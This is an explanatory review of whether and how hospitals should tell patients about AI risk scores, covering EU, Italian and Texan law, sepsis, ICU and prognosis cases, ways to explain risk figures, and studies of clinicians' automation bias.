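People who favour notifying patients often argue from the doctor-patient relationship rather than from risk. Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, describe notice as a longstanding minimum standard in clinical and research ethics. On this view, a patient who later discovers that an undisclosed score affected her care has a grievance even if the care was good, because staff let her believe something untrue about how they made their decisions.

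In *Privacy Implications of AI-Enabled Predictive Analytics in Clinical Diagnostics*, the lawyer and bioethicist Dessislava Fessenko argues that a model builds a picture of a patient's health from other people's data, without the patient taking part. She wants hospitals to explain the model and its likely errors, and to let patients refuse it and still receive care. She also wants patients who accept it to be able to see important predictions and ask for corrections.

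Doctors also draw conclusions about patients from what happened to other people, as when they worry about a smoker's lungs, so inference alone can't be what wrongs a patient. The right to correct a prediction is easier to defend, because a record may contain an old, mistaken diagnosis that often only the patient knows is wrong. It is practical for a patient to refuse when a doctor runs a risk calculator during an appointment, but harder when software rescores a thousand inpatients every 15 minutes, though a hospital could suppress one patient's alerts if it built the option in.

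In the focus groups reported in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists tended to favour notifying patients, while physicians feared that this would overwhelm patients and add paperwork. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for the type of suture they use. The comparison holds for software that affects only how staff do a job the patient has already agreed to, but not for a score that helps to decide whether the patient gets the treatment at all.

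Health leaders have not settled the matter either. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, September 2026) presents a debate between the chief health information officer of Mass General Brigham, the head of the digital health company K Health, and a cardiologist at ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research.

### The law in December 2026

Some legislators have made rules about telling patients or asking for their consent, although ethicists have not settled the question. The table shows whether each rule covers a score that runs in the background and that a clinician reviews.

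| Rule | Applies from | What patients get | Does it cover a background score that a clinician reviews? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Notice that they are dealing directly with an AI system | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | 2 December 2027 | Notice that they are subject to a listed high-risk system | Only for listed uses, such as emergency triage |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026, with little effect before December 2027 | An explanation, on request, of a decision based on a listed system | Only for listed uses |
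| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Protection from significant decisions made solely by automated means | No, if the review is genuine |
| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 7 | 10 October 2025 | Information about the use of AI in their care | Yes |
| Texas, Senate Bill 1188 | 1 September 2025 | Disclosure when a practitioner uses AI for diagnostic purposes | Probably, if the score supports a diagnosis or treatment |
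| Texas, House Bill 149 | 1 January 2026 | Disclosure of AI used in relation to a health service or treatment | Probably, though the wording is awkward |
| California, Assembly Bill 3030 | 1 January 2025 | A disclaimer on clinical messages written by generative AI | No |

The AI Act classes software as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment or if its use is listed in Annex III. A sepsis model will usually be high-risk as a device, because European device rules place software for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher (Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*). Its maker must then meet requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight. But the Act's duties to notify patients and explain decisions cover only the uses in Annex III, which include emergency triage and public authorities'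 decisions about who is eligible for health services. A hospital could therefore use a sepsis model on its wards without telling patients, but would have to notify them if it used the same model to decide the order in which emergency patients are seen.

Clinician review does not remove the duty to tell patients about listed uses. Article 26(11) of the AI Act, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, also covers systems that only "assist in making decisions" about people. Under the Act's preamble, as Mishcon de Reya sets it out, the notice should state the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. People can use that right, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, to ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety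 or fundamental rights.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on listed systems to December 2027 and on medical devices to August 2028. It did not change the starting date of Article 86, but a right that depends on a high-risk classification is of little use until the classification rules apply. The regulation also exempts systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly. Replacing a logistic regression with a new kind of model, as Epic did, would presumably count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same, so a public hospital could not keep using an old triage model without telling patients for as long as a private one could.

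Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect people. If such a decision uses health data, it requires the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 22 does not cover most risk scores because a clinician makes the decision. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, calls this a paradox, since the human review that protects patients also weakens their claim to an explanation.

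The review has to be real, however. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. A hospital whose staff nearly always follow a score could face the same argument. In 2025 the court added that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the software used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. The UK has since rewritten its version of Article 22 so that a decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", but it kept strict limits on automated decisions that use health data.

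Italy's rule is much simpler. Article 7 of Law 132/2025 gives patients a right to be informed about the use of AI in their care and leaves the final decision with the doctor. Santangelo and colleagues take it to require disclosure whenever staff use AI in a patient's care, so it should cover a risk score that runs in the background. It does not require consent, and a paragraph in an admission leaflet may be enough. A points score that experts drew up by hand, such as an early warning score, probably doesn't count as AI, so a hospital might, oddly, have to tell patients about an accurate model but not about the cruder score it replaced.

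In Texas, Senate Bill 1188 requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on the medical record. A sepsis alert fits that description fairly well, and a readmission prediction fits it less well. The state's House Bill 149 requires providers to disclose AI used "in relation to" a health service or treatment by the day they first provide it, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. But they must disclose that the patient is interacting with an AI system, which suits a chatbot better than a score in a chart. Neither law gives patients a right to refuse. California's rule does not cover risk scores, and it exempts messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed.

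### A sepsis alert

Asking for consent makes little sense when a hospital's software scores every inpatient every 15 minutes and a high score pages a nurse, who examines the patient. A patient who refused would still have her blood pressure taken and her doctors would still look out for infection, so she would lose only the extra prompt. Refusing would make her less safe if the prompt helps, and if it doesn't, the hospital should switch the model off for everyone, as Hatherley would say. For patients who are unconscious or critically unstable, Iserson would rely on the existing legal exceptions for emergency care.

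Under Cohen's reading of American law, patients would not have to be told or asked either. The approaches of Rose and Shapiro and of Mello, Char and Xu point to general notice at most, because a person checks each alert and patients have little to decide.

General notice at admission is still worth giving, because it is the only form of disclosure that reaches patients the software misses. A leaflet might explain that software helps staff look for signs of sepsis but misses some cases, and that patients and families should call a nurse if the patient feels worse, even if no one has come. No study discussed here shows that such a leaflet saves lives, but it costs little.

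It would be a mistake to tell each flagged patient about her score as soon as the alert sounds, because most flagged patients do not have sepsis. The nurse can instead say that the patient's readings prompted an extra check, then tell her what it finds.

### A score that decides who gets an intensive care bed

In the intensive care example from 2014, patients with high scores would move to intensive care only if they or their surrogates agreed. Asking for consent protects the patients the model selects, but nobody consults the patients it leaves on the ward, who have more reason to complain.

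Asking patients to consent to the ranking would not solve this. If patients could escape the ranking by refusing the score, everyone who expected a low place would refuse, and the beds would go to whoever objected most. Rose and Shapiro's factors suggest formal consent here, because the score changes care and the clinical risk is high, but an allocation rule only works if it covers everyone competing for the beds.

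Staff should instead tell patients or their families that the hospital uses a score, what it predicts, and what else the doctors considered. Patients and families also need a quick way to correct a wrong entry in the record and to ask a senior doctor to look again. This is close to what Fessenko recommends, without the right to refuse. It also meets the test that Mello, Char and Xu propose, since the possible harm is severe and a family can act on the information by pointing out a mistake or asking about a transfer. When a bed must be filled within minutes, staff may have to explain afterwards.

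The law comes closest to requiring disclosure in this case. Under Cohen's analysis, an American doctor who let the score decide would be giving it an outsized role. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR could apply if doctors routinely followed the score, and the AI Act might apply as well. Under guidance from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a public screening tool is high-risk if it assesses who is eligible, but not if it only identifies people who need preventive care and nobody uses the results to set priorities. Ranking patients for a public hospital's beds seems closer to assessing eligibility, but the guidance does not discuss intensive care.

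### A predicted risk of death that prompts a conversation

Some hospitals use a model to identify patients who are likely to die within, say, a year, so that doctors can ask them what care they want near the end of life. That conversation may lead a patient to give up treatment that could have prolonged her life. A scheme based on physical risk would still rank the model low, because its score leads only to a conversation.

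Drabiak (2022), in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, describes how such a prediction can be self-fulfilling. If software predicts a poor outcome for a cancer patient and her doctor therefore suggests palliative care instead of treatment aimed at a cure, she may die sooner. Her death would then seem to confirm the prediction, and neither she nor her doctor would learn of the error.

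A patient's prognosis is material when she is deciding whether to continue treatment, so she needs to know how uncertain it is and whether the estimate comes mainly from a model. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of dying within a year, about 60 of them will be alive when the year ends. A patient who learns only that a computer chose her for a conversation about her prognosis could easily think that she is about to die.

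Santangelo and colleagues recommend giving patients the model's estimate, its uncertainty and the clinician's own assessment, and letting them ask for an assessment without AI. This is feasible here because the decision is rarely urgent. The doctor should also ask whether the patient wants to talk about her outlook before discussing it. If she agrees, she is consenting to the conversation and not to the use of the software, which has already produced its score.

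How much the doctor should say about the model depends on what it contributed. If the score only reminded her to have a conversation she would have with any patient this ill, mentioning it adds little, though she should answer honestly if the patient asks. If she would not have raised the subject without the score, she should say so and explain whether her own examination supports the score.

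## Explaining a risk score to a patient

Patients who are told about a model may not understand it. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports the Pew survey of 3,488 American adults mentioned earlier. In that survey, 16% said that a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, and 22% of those said they understood its use extremely or very well. To explain a risk score better, clinicians need to know what patients want to hear and how to explain to one person a number that describes a group.

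### What patients say they want

In the Pew survey, 72% of adults said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care. About 80% wanted to know if AI helped to make a diagnosis, and 56% wanted to know if it helped to schedule appointments. Pew did not ask about risk scores. Sixty-three percent wanted more say over whether providers use AI, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had. In 2023, Platt and colleagues had found that fewer than 5% of 2,021 adults thought it unimportant to be told about AI use.

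These are the strongest surveys available, because both samples represent the whole adult population. But it is easy to tell a pollster that you would like more information, so the answers may overstate how much people want it. Both surveys also found that White adults were more interested than Black adults in being told, at least about clinical uses. Platt and colleagues think this suggests that notice may be necessary but not sufficient.

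Hospital patients give similar answers, though the evidence is weaker. Phelps, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, surveyed 313 patients of San Francisco's public hospital system. Of these, 92% wanted to be told when staff used AI in their care, and 82% wanted a clinician to oversee it. About 64% would trust AI recommendations given to their doctors, including predictions of sepsis and readmission. But only 5% of the patients contacted responded, and people who ignore a survey about AI may also care less about being told when it is used. White patients made up 49% of respondents but 22% of the hospital's patients, and weighting the answers only reduced their share to 40%.

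Patients agree less about whether doctors should ask permission to use AI. In the University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare*, a national survey from November 2025, 54% wanted doctors to ask each time they used AI for clinical purposes such as diagnosis, 32% wanted only notice, and 14% wanted neither. Each respondent answered one of three sets of questions, so these figures come from roughly 1,000 people. For billing and scheduling, 45% wanted to give permission, which suggests a general wariness of AI more than a judgement about medical risk. Probably few respondents were thinking of a model that runs continuously, such as a sepsis model that rescores a patient 96 times a day.

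People who had thought about hospital care for longer were less insistent. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) studied members of patient advisory councils, which advise hospitals on care, at nine hospitals in one network. Twenty-one members rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 20 of them gave interviews of about 20 minutes.

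| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| All patients should be informed about how AI is used in their care | 4.48 |
| Patients should have the option to opt out | 3.33 |
| AI should have sole responsibility for treatment decisions | 1.38 |

The members strongly wanted information and firmly rejected treatment decisions made by AI alone, but were close to neutral on opting out. All but one were White and 17 had a degree, so they do not represent patients in general. The researchers used a language model for the first round of coding the interviews. Three of them coded a sample by hand and agreed only moderately with the model and with one another, so the interview themes are less certain than the ratings.

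An average near the middle can hide disagreement, and Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025) found that patients were split over consent in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*. Over two days in late 2022, 42 patients typed their views on four imagined uses of AI in heart care, including a sepsis monitor for patients recovering from surgery. Some assumed that doctors would use AI without asking, some thought one general consent was enough, and others wanted to consent every time. The participants came from a registry of research volunteers, and about 80% had a degree.

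They agreed more on what they wanted to know. They asked who made the tool, how accurate it was, whether it had been tested on people like them, what its limits were, who would see their data, what it would cost them and what it added to ordinary care. Most wanted to hear this from their own doctor. Stein and colleagues' interviewees did too, and wanted to hear it well before any emergency.

Not every patient wants an explanation. One patient in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said of his doctor's AI, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* reports on three discussion groups with 19 people in Houston in 2025, where one clinician expected to spend most of each visit explaining AI. That worry is reasonable if every program needs an explanation, but less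 so if a leaflet covers the background software and doctors save their time for scores that are relevant to a patient's own decision.

### What a 12% risk means for one person

Suppose a 70-year-old woman is considering a planned hernia operation, and the hospital's model gives her a 12% risk of a serious complication within a month. These figures are invented.

A patient with a 12% predicted risk of a serious complication will either have one or not, so the 12% describes a group she belongs to. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest that a doctor describe the predicted outcomes for 100 people with the patient's characteristics. Here about 12 would have a serious complication and 88 would not. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, people consistently understand such statements, called natural frequencies, better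 than percentages, partly because they make clear which group the number refers to.

"People like you" means people who resemble the patient in the facts the model uses. Suppose 1,000 past patients had a score of 12%, and 120 of them had a serious complication. The model does not take into account whether patients can climb two flights of stairs. Of the 600 who could, 48 (8%) had a complication, compared with 72 (18%) of the 400 who could not. A doctor who knows only the score should say 12%, while one who also knows that this patient can climb the stairs should say about 8%. Neither number is wrong, because they describe different groups.

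This is why no model can reveal a patient's "true" personal risk. Similarly, Post, Badea and colleagues (2022) point out in *Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine* that a patient cannot learn from a one-year survival rate of 50% how long she in particular will live.

### How sure is the number?

Even if the 12% is exactly right, nobody knows whether this patient will be one of the 12 in 100 affected. The 12% may also be wrong, because a different sample of patients would have produced a slightly different model. Riley and colleagues want models to show this second kind of uncertainty as a range. CRASH, a calculator for patients with head injuries, already does. For one hypothetical 54-year-old, it estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 48% to 69%.

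The range of uncertainty around a patient's risk score depends heavily on how many patients the developers had data on. Riley and colleagues built two versions of a model that predicts death after a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from 500. The version built from 500 patients estimated one person's risk at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%, so wide that a doctor could hardly base a decision on it.

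A hospital can also estimate a range from its own results. If n past patients had about the same score, and a share p of them had the outcome, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 48 of 400 local patients with scores near 12% had a serious complication, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 15%. With 12 out of 100, it would run from about 6% to 18%. The interval allows only for chance, not for changes in the hospital's patients since the data were collected or for complications that nobody recorded.

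Riley and colleagues think the range matters most when it could change the decision, and they do not think doctors should recite it to everyone. Their example is a man with a 0.5% estimated risk of prostate cancer and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he is 85 and has several other illnesses, he may decide against a biopsy whatever the exact risk. If he is 40 and healthy, the possibility of a 10% risk may lead him to ask for more tests. In the hernia example, if the hospital offers closer monitoring to anyone with a risk above 7%, the patient would qualify at either 9% or 15%, so the range matters little for that choice. It could matter more to a patient who is unsure whether to have the operation.

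Patients differ in whether they want to hear how uncertain a risk score is. In groups that Riley and colleagues consulted, people generally wanted to know how uncertain their own prediction was, but one member acknowledged that some patients would rather not. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, hearing about unlikely but frightening diagnoses worried some participants, while others found a fuller account reassuring. A doctor who mentions uncertainty should probably give numbers. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* found that vague statements such as "there is some uncertainty" may reduce trust more than a numerical range does, although the effects were fairly small.

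### What testing with patients changed

Doctors and designers cannot easily guess which explanations will work. Predict, a British website launched around 2010, estimates how much treatments such as chemotherapy would improve a woman's chance of survival after breast cancer surgery. Its statistical model had passed many tests, but nobody had checked whether people understood the page. *Redevelopment of the Predict* (Farmer, Pearson and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Cambridge team redesigned the site with patients, clinicians and members of the public.

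The team asked 50 members of the public to read survival figures from the old page's stacked bar chart. For women who had no further treatment, 92% answered correctly, compared with 58% for hormone therapy and 46% for hormone therapy plus chemotherapy. Those who got it wrong had reported the extra survival from a treatment instead of the total, though some may have misread the question rather than the chart.

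Other problems were emotional. Some patients on internet forums did not want to know their chances, and others said they could learn nothing about themselves from an average. Some were surprised by how little a treatment would help them, and wanted to weigh its benefit against the side effects. The redesigned site shows the same result in five ways, including a table, a survival curve and plain text. It also shows how many women would survive if none died of breast cancer, which is the most any treatment could achieve. Opinions on uncertainty ranges were mixed, so the site hides them until a user asks for them.

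The team also tried icon arrays, which show 100 small figures with those who will have the outcome coloured in. The public group found human figures too upsetting for deaths from cancer and preferred abstract shapes. Yet in *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a randomised survey, respondents liked an array of 100 people best and read it correctly most often. An array of 100 circles came next. A clinician discussing death or serious harm can therefore use circles and probably lose little clarity.

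The evidence for Predict is also limited, because only 12 patients tried the working version and all were past the stage at which women use it. In *Risky business* (2021), Walsh, McKillop and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2019 and found only ten studies of how to communicate a predictive model's results to patients. In one, people with diabetes overestimated their risk of heart disease and stroke by 2 to 30 times, so a doctor should ask what a patient expects before giving her a number. Another, on stroke treatment, suggested that patients take in risks poorly under extreme stress. The hernia patient should therefore hear her score in the clinic weeks before surgery, rather than on the morning of the operation.

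### What a surgeon could say

The surgeon could begin by asking the hernia patient whether she wants to know how likely a serious complication is. If she does, the surgeon might continue:

> "Out of 100 people with records like yours who have this operation, about 12 have a serious complication within a month, such as pneumonia, a heart attack or a second operation. The other 88 don't, and nobody can tell which group you would be in. Among everyone who has this operation here, it's about 6 in 100. A computer program worked out your number by comparing your age, blood tests and illnesses with those of past patients. We checked it on our own patients, and for people with your score the true figure is probably between 9 and 15 in 100. The program doesn't take into account that you can climb two flights of stairs without stopping. People who can do that tend to do better, so I think your risk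 is a bit lower than 12 in 100. Because of your score, I'd like you to spend the first night on a ward where nurses can watch you more closely, and I'd suggest six weeks of exercise with a physiotherapist before the operation. You can have the operation now, get fitter first, or leave the hernia alone. If you leave it, it will probably go on hurting, and each year about 2 in 100 people with a hernia like yours need an emergency operation. You don't have to decide today. Could you tell me in your own words what you've understood, so I can see whether I've explained it well?"

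This explanation takes about two minutes. The patient can compare her 12 with the average for the operation. The risk of leaving the hernia untreated matters just as much, because she cannot judge from a complication rate alone whether surgery is worthwhile. The surgeon avoids comparing the risk with road accidents or lightning. Some of the experts in *Option talk and risk communication with people with limited health literacy* warned that such comparisons can confuse patients or belittle their fears, and patients with limited health literacy did not find them useful.

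The surgeon also says she thinks the score is too high. Stein and colleagues argue that clinicians need not tell patients when they discount a model's output, because patients trust them to make that judgement. This is sensible when a nurse checks a sepsis alert and finds nothing wrong. But the hernia patient is using the score to make her own decision, so she needs to know that her surgeon doubts it.

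There is some evidence that such conversations help. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, a randomised trial in surgical patients, compared a structured conversation about AI-related information with general supportive conversation. Patients who had the structured conversation were less uncertain about AI, found the information clearer and trusted their clinical team more. The difference in uncertainty was about 2.5 standard deviations, so large that the questionnaire may have covered much the same points as the conversation. Patients who feel less uncertain also don't necessarily make better decisions.

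The hospital could instead put a clause in its admission form: "We may use automated systems, including artificial intelligence, to support your care and our operations." A patient who signs this does not learn that a model has scored her, what it predicted, how often it is wrong or whether it changed her treatment, and she has nobody to ask. Some hospitals plan to do even less. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, an evaluation in England, found that four hospital networks intended to inform patients through posters, leaflets or the media, two had no plans to inform them, and one would tell only those who asked.

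Short general notices can still prepare patients for a longer talk. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes one sentence saying that AI will assist the clinician, a 30-second summary of its purpose and limits, and a link for anyone who wants more. The clinician then asks the patient to explain it back. This would be a good introduction for the hernia patient, but she would still need to know her own risk score and what it means for her choices.

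### When a patient declines

A patient who declines a risk score may object to the software, to a company seeing her data, or to hearing a frightening number. Staff should ask which, because some objections are easier to address than others.

| What the patient declines | Can staff respect this? | What may change in her care |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing her number | Yes | She knows less when she decides, though the surgeon can still explain the main risks in general terms |
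| A calculator that the surgeon runs in the clinic | Yes, if the surgeon asks first | The surgeon relies on her own judgement and the average for the operation |
| An alert that runs in the background on the ward | Only if the software can suppress one patient's alerts | Nurses lose a prompt and may need to check her more often |
| A ranking for scarce beds | No, unless she leaves the queue | She can ask a senior doctor to review her place |

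A physician in the Houston groups could not think of a way to switch some models off for a single patient. He also wondered whether a patient who objected would have to go without his care. If so, the patient's signature would not amount to consent. Some participants suggested telling patients about AI without offering an opt-out, which is at least honest when nobody can switch the software off.

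Refusing an AI tool does not always make care worse. In one example from Stein and colleagues, a patient refuses software that listens to the visit and drafts the notes. The doctor writes the notes herself, and the patient runs no extra risk. In another, a patient refuses a chatbot that has been shown to make therapy for depression more effective, and she may do worse as a result. Stein and colleagues recommend simply asking for the patient's agreement when refusal is harmless. When refusal adds risk, they say the clinician should explain the risks, benefits and alternatives, as with any refusal of treatment, and then accept the patient's decision.

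For many risk models, it is hard to explain to a patient what refusing would mean, because the hospital has never compared patients' outcomes with and without the model. A doctor who warns that refusing a sepsis alert is dangerous may be overstating what is known. She can say instead that the alert sometimes prompts an earlier check, and that the nurses' usual checks will continue either way. The hospital should record the refusal where the next shift will see it, and say who will make any extra checks.

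If the record system calculates the hernia patient's score before her appointment, the surgeon may see it before the patient can object. The surgeon can leave the score out of the discussion, but she should admit she has seen it, because she cannot be sure it has not affected her advice.

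## How a displayed score changes a clinician's judgement

A surgeon who has seen a patient's risk score cannot easily tell how far it has shifted her own opinion. Researchers have mostly studied this effect in experiments where they give clinicians a wrong prediction, and a large share of clinicians accept it. Field studies more often describe clinicians who ignore scores and alerts.

### Wrong alerts and absent alerts

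*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an article on medical AI and liability, distinguishes two errors that clinicians make when they depend on computer advice. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, and an error of omission is failing to act because the computer gave no prompt. With a sepsis model, a doctor makes the first error if an alert leads her to give antibiotics to a patient who doesn't need them. A nurse makes the second if the lack of an alert leads her to examine a confused, feverish patient less closely.

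Reviewers can count errors of commission because the record shows the alert, the order for antibiotics and the negative culture, but it has no entry for an examination that nobody did. In the Houston emergency departments, Ostermayer and colleagues counted 2,253 visits by septic patients with an alert and 3,180 without one. A hospital can list the 3,180, but it cannot tell from the list which of those patients clinicians would have noticed sooner if there had been no model to wait for.

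A model can cause such errors while improving a hospital's overall results. Suppose that 100 inpatients develop sepsis in a year and that, without a model, nurses would notice half of them early. The model flags 60 of the 100, and nurses notice all 60 early. Among the 40 it does not flag, they notice 12 early instead of 20, because they have come to expect an alert. Early recognition rises from 50 patients to 72, so the hospital can reasonably call the model a success, but eight patients miss early treatment they would have had without it. To detect this, the hospital would have to compare unflagged patients before and after the launch, which requires scoring the earlier patients in a silent run or from old records.

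### Why clinicians may defer to a score

One explanation psychologists offer for a score's influence is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces or to overlook what it does not flag. *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots and infectious disease, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information". On this account, a clinician shown a score stops gathering information too soon.

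Anchoring is people's tendency to start from the first number they see and adjust it too little. A doctor who would have put a patient's risk at 30% might settle on 18% if she sees a score of 10% first. Moving towards the score can be reasonable, because the model may have used a laboratory trend that she overlooked. It becomes over-reliance if what she found at the bedside should have kept her near 30%.

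People also look for evidence that confirms what they already expect. A doctor who sees a high sepsis score may search for signs of infection and find some, since many ill patients have a fast pulse or a raised white cell count. She may then ask too few questions about heart failure or a blood clot in the lung, which can also cause a fast pulse.

Clinicians can also each rely on a colleague or the software to catch a problem. MedPath's copy of the registration for a trial described below lists this "diffusion of responsibility" among the likely mechanisms. A doctor may assume that a nurse has examined the patient, while the nurse assumes that the software would have flagged anything serious. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care quality, warns that keeping a human in charge relies on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

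These mechanisms are hard to tell apart because each predicts that a clinician's judgement will move towards the score. The role of time pressure is also uncertain. The article on no-fault compensation lists time pressure and a high workload among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites one experiment in which people relied on automation more when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. It also cites 1992 research by Lee and Moray, which found that people tend to follow a system when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

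### Physicians and a drug with the wrong label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would correct a wrong classification if they could see its results. They recruited physicians through an online survey platform for two experiments and, after exclusions, analysed the answers of 105 in the first and 118 in the second. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, with an invented disease called "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to an unproven drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

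The labels were wrong, because both groups responded identically. The drug worked fairly well in the first experiment but did nothing in the second, where 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| Experiment and label | Recovery with drug | Recovery without drug | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
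|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, highly sensitive | 70% | 20% | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, less sensitive | 70% | 20% | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2, highly sensitive | 70% | 70% | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, less sensitive | 70% | 70% | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' average rating for the "less sensitive" patients was almost exactly right, yet they withheld a useful drug from 44% of them. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the "less sensitive" patients, because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who looked only at recoveries would therefore have thought the AI's labels were correct.

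A physician had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to discover that the second drug was useless. In the "highly sensitive" group, a typical physician treated about 23 patients, of whom 16 recovered, and left 7 untreated, of whom 5 recovered. The many recoveries after treatment are easier to notice than the similar recovery rate among so few untreated patients. The "less sensitive" group offered a much better comparison, with about 11 treated patients and 19 untreated, but physicians still gave the drug an average rating of 47 there. Those who had treated more of these patients tended to rate the drug higher.

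Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who liked AI, or who thought this system reliable, to follow the labels more closely. Neither attitude made a significant difference in the first experiment, the only one that measured them. So a hospital can't assume that its sceptical doctors are unaffected by the labels.

The researchers advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. The physicians saw no medical history, had no other illnesses to consider and could choose between only two actions. The researchers also relied on their word that they were doctors. Nobody told the physicians whether the AI had passed any tests, and they probably assumed that it had. Because they knew nothing about the disease, following the label may have been sensible, much as doctors follow a guideline. Vinas and colleagues reply that the ratings, at least, should have reflected the recoveries that the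 physicians had just seen.

The experiments also had no group of physicians who saw patients without labels. The gap of about 20 points between the two groups' ratings is good evidence that labels affect judgement, but part of the overrating in the second experiment probably had nothing to do with AI, because people often believe a useless treatment works when most patients recover anyway.

### Biased predictions, with and without explanations

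Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) used more realistic cases in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause in each patient. Without AI, 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct.

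The clinicians then saw some cases with predictions from an ordinary model and others with predictions from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

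| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, and Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, a difference that chance could explain, although the data do not rule out a benefit of up to 7 points. Most of the lost accuracy came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients. Many may therefore not have recognised the highlighted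 features as a sign of bias.

The harm from a biased prediction was about four times the benefit of an ordinary one. On these figures, if predictions were biased for more than about one patient in five, clinicians would do worse on average with the software than without it. Models have improved since the experiment ran in 2022 and early 2023, so errors should be rarer, but the experiment measured how clinicians respond when an error does occur.

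Wrong suggestions from software can mislead even experienced clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. Real software that had passed its tests should be wrong less often than this simulated system.

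There is also evidence from real care with a much older technology, software that reads electrocardiograms. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label a quarter of the time, and in 10% of cases patients got unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

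### Doctors trained to use AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. In mid-2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary medical references. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

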